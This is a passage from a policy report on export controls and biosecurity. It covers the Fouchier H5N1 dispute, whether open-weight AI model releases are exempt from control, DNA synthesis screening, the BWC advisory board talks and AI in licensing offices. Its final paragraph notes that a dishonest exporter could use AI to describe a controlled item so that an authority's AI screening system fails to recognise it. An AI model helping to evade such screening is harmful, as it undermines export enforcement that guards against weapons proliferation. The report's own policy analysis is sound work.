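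The Haarlem arguments show a flaw in the definition, which depends on whether research has a practical aim but does not say whether officials should judge a whole project or each experiment. The ministry judged each experiment. Since most laboratory studies include steps with a practical purpose, this approach would leave little of the exemption. Fouchier preferred to judge the project as a whole, which would let a scientist escape control by describing the project in general enough terms.

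Charatsis added that the boundary is becoming harder to find because universities work more with companies and researchers adapt the stated aims of their projects to attract funding. The OECD manual that defines these categories for statistics has a class of "oriented" basic research, which scientists carry out expecting it to help solve practical problems. He wondered whether the H5N1 work belonged in that class.

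Bauer and Bromley wanted detailed guidance on the disputed terms and more contact between governments and academics, but they did not propose to exempt universities altogether. They warned that researchers on EU-funded projects could come under export controls without knowing it, and that few European universities had compliance procedures. They also expected academics to resist restrictions, because an open exchange of ideas is central to academic work.

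The number of papers also makes licensing difficult. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year on pathogens on the control list. Charatsis thought that licensing all of them would burden both scientists and officials. A licence also normally names an end user, whereas anyone can read a published article. The Dutch authorities avoided this difficulty by treating the manuscript as an export to an American journal.

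### AI models that anyone can download

A developer who releases a model's weights for public download cannot name the end users either. Bauer's joint texts of 2016 and 2019 predate powerful open-weight language models, so whether such a release is exempt from control has to be worked out from the wording of the EU rules. Brockmann's analysis suggests that most general-purpose models do not need an exemption because they are unlikely to meet the tests for control. The question arises for a model that does meet them, such as one built to recognise warships for a missile's guidance system.

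Once the warship model is online under a licence that lets anyone copy it, the public-domain exemption apparently allows other people to send it abroad freely. But some developers attach conditions that go beyond ordinary copyright. A ban on passing the weights to certain people would probably take the model outside the exemption, while a ban on certain uses probably would not, so two models that are equally easy to download could have different legal statuses.

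The first release is harder to justify under the exemption, because the weights are not yet public. If a government followed the Dutch ministry's reasoning, the developer would need a licence before uploading them, even if all the training images were already public. Fouchier made a similar argument in Haarlem, that his methods were already public, and it did not help him. Since the annulment, this reasoning binds nobody. A licence requirement would also be difficult to enforce, because a government can punish a developer who uploads a controlled model without a licence but cannot recall the copies. The exemption's wording does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful publication, so later users might still be able to rely on it.

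If an arms manufacturer downloads an open model, trains it further on its own labelled warship images and emails the new weights to a partner abroad, the exemption does not cover the transfer, because nobody has published that version.

The need for tacit knowledge is less reassuring for a trained model than for a scientific paper. A reader of Fouchier's article would have needed a laboratory and years of training to repeat the work. Fitting a recognition model into a missile also takes engineering skill, but the model already works, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

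## Where controls help, and what other tools must do

Bauer and her co-authors still saw a use for export controls despite weak enforcement and slow-moving lists. In *Bio Plus X*, Brockmann, Bauer and colleagues noted that catch-all controls already apply to unlisted items if the buyer wants them for biological weapons. They also recorded which countries make the most advanced metal printers, information that suggests another condition under which a control can work.

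### Known buyers and few suppliers

Catch-all controls can cover unlisted items, such as small drones. The MTCR lists only large drones, although someone could fit a hobby drone with a spray tank and a pathogen. But its guidelines call for a "strong presumption to deny" any export, listed or not, if there is persuasive information that the buyer intends it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The same kind of control covered bioprinters, which print living tissue and were also missing from the lists in 2019.

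The catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction applies even without an arms embargo, so an EU company could in principle need a licence to send an unlisted AI model to a biological weapons programme in any country outside the EU. But the control only works if somebody knows about the programme. It is also little use against a terrorist who buys a drone in a shop, and Brockmann and colleagues accepted that export controls could hardly keep ordinary commercial robots away from terrorists.

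A list entry can work without this knowledge, because it requires a licence whoever the buyer is. It is most useful when refused buyers have no other supplier. In 2018 high-end metal printers and their powders came mostly from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and a few other European countries, all of which belonged to the regimes. If those governments had agreed on a control, they could have kept the best machines from most buyers they distrusted. But researchers were working on bioprinting all over the world, including in countries outside the regimes, and cheap plastic printers came largely from the United States and China. Even an advantage like the one in metal printing lasts only until a manufacturer outside the regimes builds comparable machines.

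This report applies the condition to AI to test the joint argument; Bauer does not make this claim herself. General-purpose models meet the condition poorly. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Australia Group. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these models was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model was about six months behind.

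If every member of Wassenaar stopped its companies from publishing model weights, a foreign buyer could still download the Chinese model, which is better than the American one. Controlling the weights of closed models instead would deny the buyer roughly three months of progress, a short delay for a weapons programme that takes years. The gap may be wider for a particular military or biological skill, since Raschka's figure comes from general benchmarks. Controls are also more likely to help with a narrow model, such as one that recognises warships, if only a few navies and arms companies have the labelled images needed to train it.

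### Costs to health and trade

Brockmann and colleagues warned that export controls can delay diagnostic equipment during a health crisis unless a government has an emergency procedure. Laboratories also regularly send each other pathogen samples to check their tests and follow outbreaks. These shipments protect people and animals, but they can also spread a dangerous organism by accident or allow someone to obtain it for misuse.

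The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains the same tension. Brockmann and Héau (2025) explain in the SIPRI paper *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* that Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, which is why many of them have export controls. Article X commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. An importing country that cannot get a fermenter or a vaccine strain may think the exporting country is breaching Article X, while the exporting country thinks it is complying with Article III.

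Export controls mostly take up companies' time and staff. Brockmann and Héau found that many exporters, especially smaller ones, cannot work out whether a general licence covers them. These exporters apply for single licences instead, which lengthens the queue for everyone. The problem is worse in biology because many exporters are universities, hospitals and research institutes, which may not think of themselves as exporters. Brockmann and colleagues noted that newer fields often had no industry or scientific association through which officials could contact the people working in them.

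These costs are hardest to justify where the supplier condition fails, because legitimate users wait for a licence while a weapons programme buys elsewhere.

### Bauer on institutions, and the "Biology Plus X" working group

Bauer said in SIPRI's 2019 press release that treaties and ministries do not match technical realities. The joint report makes this point in almost the same words, and explains that technologies combine freely while each forum has a mandate for its own subject. As a result, most forums had not discussed convergence.

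With a drone that sprays a pathogen, for example, the MTCR covers the drone and the Australia Group covers the pathogen. Within a single government, the health ministry may understand the disease, while the economics ministry licenses the drone and diplomats negotiate the treaty.

Brockmann and colleagues therefore proposed that each government set up a "Biology Plus X" working group. It would bring together officials from the ministries of foreign affairs, economy, health, science and education, and from the export licensing and enforcement authorities. Members would continuously exchange information and coordinate how the government follows new technology, warns researchers and applies controls. The government would also map the universities, institutes and companies combining biology with the other technologies, so that officials know whom to contact. Parliaments with technology assessment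 offices could ask them to study the subject.

This is the easiest of the proposals to carry out because a government can do all of it without anyone else's consent. A working group improves what officials know, but it doesn't give them new powers or address the mismatch between treaties.

### The scientific advisory board

The Biological Weapons Convention bans any biological agent or toxin that has no peaceful justification, rather than relying on a list, so it covers a newly invented pathogen from the start. Its members still have to notice new technology and agree on what it means, and in 2019 they were poorly equipped for this. Brockmann and colleagues found that only the same few governments regularly submitted papers on science. Outside experts could take part in substantial discussions only at side events. The treaty's support office had three staff, and in 2018 members shortened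 their annual meeting because of unpaid contributions.

The report recommended a scientific advisory board like the one that serves the Chemical Weapons Convention. That board has 25 experts who serve in a personal capacity, report regularly on new science and answer members' questions. They can set up temporary groups to bring in other specialists. The proposed biological board would follow fields outside biology too, including AI, and could suggest policies if members asked for them.

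Governments have since come close to creating something similar. A 2022 review conference proposed a mechanism for scientific advice and left the details to a working group, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), observer Richard Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva. The working group decides by consensus. When it met in August 2026, its chair pointed to recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature.

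Delegates had long agreed that the experts would act as individuals, but not on what should happen if an expert hid a conflict of interest, or whether the annual meeting or only the five-yearly review conference should consider the reports. The United States was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on wording about geographical and gender balance. Some of these disagreements narrowed during the week. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary by two Nuclear Threat Initiative staff members, reported progress on reporting schedules, including annual reports to members.

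Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because governments may abandon any agreed paragraph if they cannot agree on the whole document. Part of the difficulty is a long-running trade dispute in which exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a transfer and importing countries want to limit refusals. This dispute can delay scientific advice that has little to do with export controls, because the 2022 conference paired the scientific mechanism with another for international cooperation, and delegates have drafted the two to mirror each other.

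The working group had five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. At the session's opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and technology (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better. Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin had foreseen in 2019 that discussions might move outside the convention if it had too little meeting time or no adequate way to review science.

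### Screening customers

Several of the report's other proposals don't need a treaty. The most developed one concerns companies that make DNA from genetic sequences customers send them and post it back. SIPRI's *Combating new bioweapon risks* (2026), an interview with Bauer's colleague Miranda Smith, describes how a small Canadian team reconstructed the horsepox virus in 2017 from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier. The work took less than six months and cost less than $100,000, though it needed expert virologists and a suitable laboratory. Information about most dangerous pathogens is already public, so the DNA order is one of the few points at which somebody can still ask questions.

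In 2009 a group of DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders for possible misuse. They check who the customer is and keep records that let staff review doubtful orders individually and confirm what the DNA is for. According to Brockmann and colleagues, the consortium's seven members had about 80 per cent of the international commercial market in 2019. But screening is expensive, which discourages smaller companies. Long supply chains can also hide the final user, and a supplier may not notice that several harmless-looking orders belong together.

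The three authors wanted companies outside the consortium, and other biotechnology firms, to adopt the same standards. Cloud laboratories, which already required customers to have an affiliation, could build databases of past orders and use them to draw up lists of trusted customers. Governments could discuss common guidance on screening for these laboratories. Makers of commercial drones could agree on an industry standard for no-fly zones in the drones' software. The Chinese company DJI had already programmed no-fly zones for some conflict areas.

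### Funders, universities and hobbyists

Research funders can act earlier than licensing offices. In 2005 three British funders, including the Wellcome Trust, changed their application forms to ask about possible misuse. From 2014, applicants to the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme had to declare whether their project involved dual-use goods or transfers that needed an export licence, and explain how they would comply. A scientist who fills in such a form considers these questions before the experiment, whereas Ron Fouchier's dispute with the Dutch authorities began when he already had a manuscript. Brockmann and colleagues wanted more funders in more countries to set such conditions, with more attention to the riskiest research.

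They also proposed compulsory courses on research ethics, biosafety and the law for all natural science students, starting at undergraduate level and becoming more advanced for doctoral students. In 2019 there seemed to be few such courses, if any. Universities would run the courses, and governments might help to pay for them. The proposal is modest, but it bears on a weakness in the controls on know-how, which depend on researchers recognising controlled technology in their own work.

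One objection is that a terrorist will ignore a code of conduct and a careless company will not join a consortium. The three authors replied that scientists understand the implications of their own work best, and that standards are more likely to work if scientists help write them. That reply addresses ignorance well but does little to address malice, and the authors did not claim otherwise. Amateur biologists, for example, had agreed on codes of ethics in 2011 that promised peaceful use, but the authors thought such a promise would have little effect unless people understood how someone could misuse their work.

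Customer screening holds up better against the objection because a malicious customer cannot opt out of it, although a supplier can. In 2019, about a fifth of the market was outside the consortium. Companies may also volunteer in order to avoid regulation. The report mentions an allegation that large technology firms founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 partly because they feared that regulators would otherwise restrict them. Standards set for this reason can still be useful, but firms that want to avoid regulation have little reason to set themselves expensive rules.

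### The European Biotech Act

Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin hoped that wider voluntary screening would reduce the risk without a large expansion of government regulation. The European Commission has since proposed making screening mandatory. Its European Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, is mainly about making European biotechnology more competitive, but one chapter would require every company that sells synthetic genetic material in the EU to follow common screening rules. Smith said these would be the first binding rules in the world to cover all suppliers selling into a single market.

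This rule would close much of the gap that a voluntary consortium leaves, at least for sales to European customers. It would also avoid a weakness of export controls, which bind only suppliers in the countries that adopt them. A Chinese or American company would have to comply as soon as it sold to a customer in the EU. But a buyer elsewhere could still order from a supplier that does no European business.

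The Act is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament proposed thousands of amendments in July 2026. Negotiations resumed in September with the goal of a December vote, though Smith thought the date might slip. She argued that the Act could help EU countries meet their obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention. She also thought it revealing about the condition of multilateral arms control that such a measure came from market pressure.

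### Better audits, and AI in the licensing office

The report also recommended that governments give their licensing and enforcement authorities more money and expertise for company audits. Countries that already had capable auditors could specialise by sector, for example in biotechnology or in gene synthesis alone.

Six years later, Brockmann and Héau found that in most countries the staff, money and equipment of export control authorities still had not kept up with growing trade and longer control lists. Exporters waited longer for licences and got less help with classification.

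Their paper examines whether AI could do some of the licensing work. A licensing authority could train a large language model on its past applications and decisions. For each new application, the model would suggest a classification and compare it with the exporter's own, and could flag documents that resembled earlier false ones. An official would then review the case and decide. The model might also identify companies that had applied for several single licences when a general one would do.

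Few licensing authorities had adopted such tools by December 2025. The most concrete example was in South Korea, where a nuclear control institute used an AI system to make a first classification of the many items that go into power plants and research reactors. Customs services had adopted AI faster. Licensing offices face particular obstacles because their files contain sensitive commercial information that the law may bar them from using to train AI, and their computer systems often cannot exchange data with those of other agencies.

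Brockmann and Héau also considered shared digital ledgers for the certificates in which buyers state who will use an item and for what. Smugglers sometimes remove a clause that forbids re-export, and a ledger that records every change would make this easier to detect. But it would not stop someone from entering a false document, and interest in the idea had slowed.

Exporters are buying AI compliance tools faster than governments are, so officials will have to audit decisions that a company's software helped make. Brockmann and Héau wanted authorities to tell companies what records to keep and how to show the reasoning behind a result. They warned that a dishonest exporter could use the same technology to describe a controlled item so that an authority's system would not recognise it.
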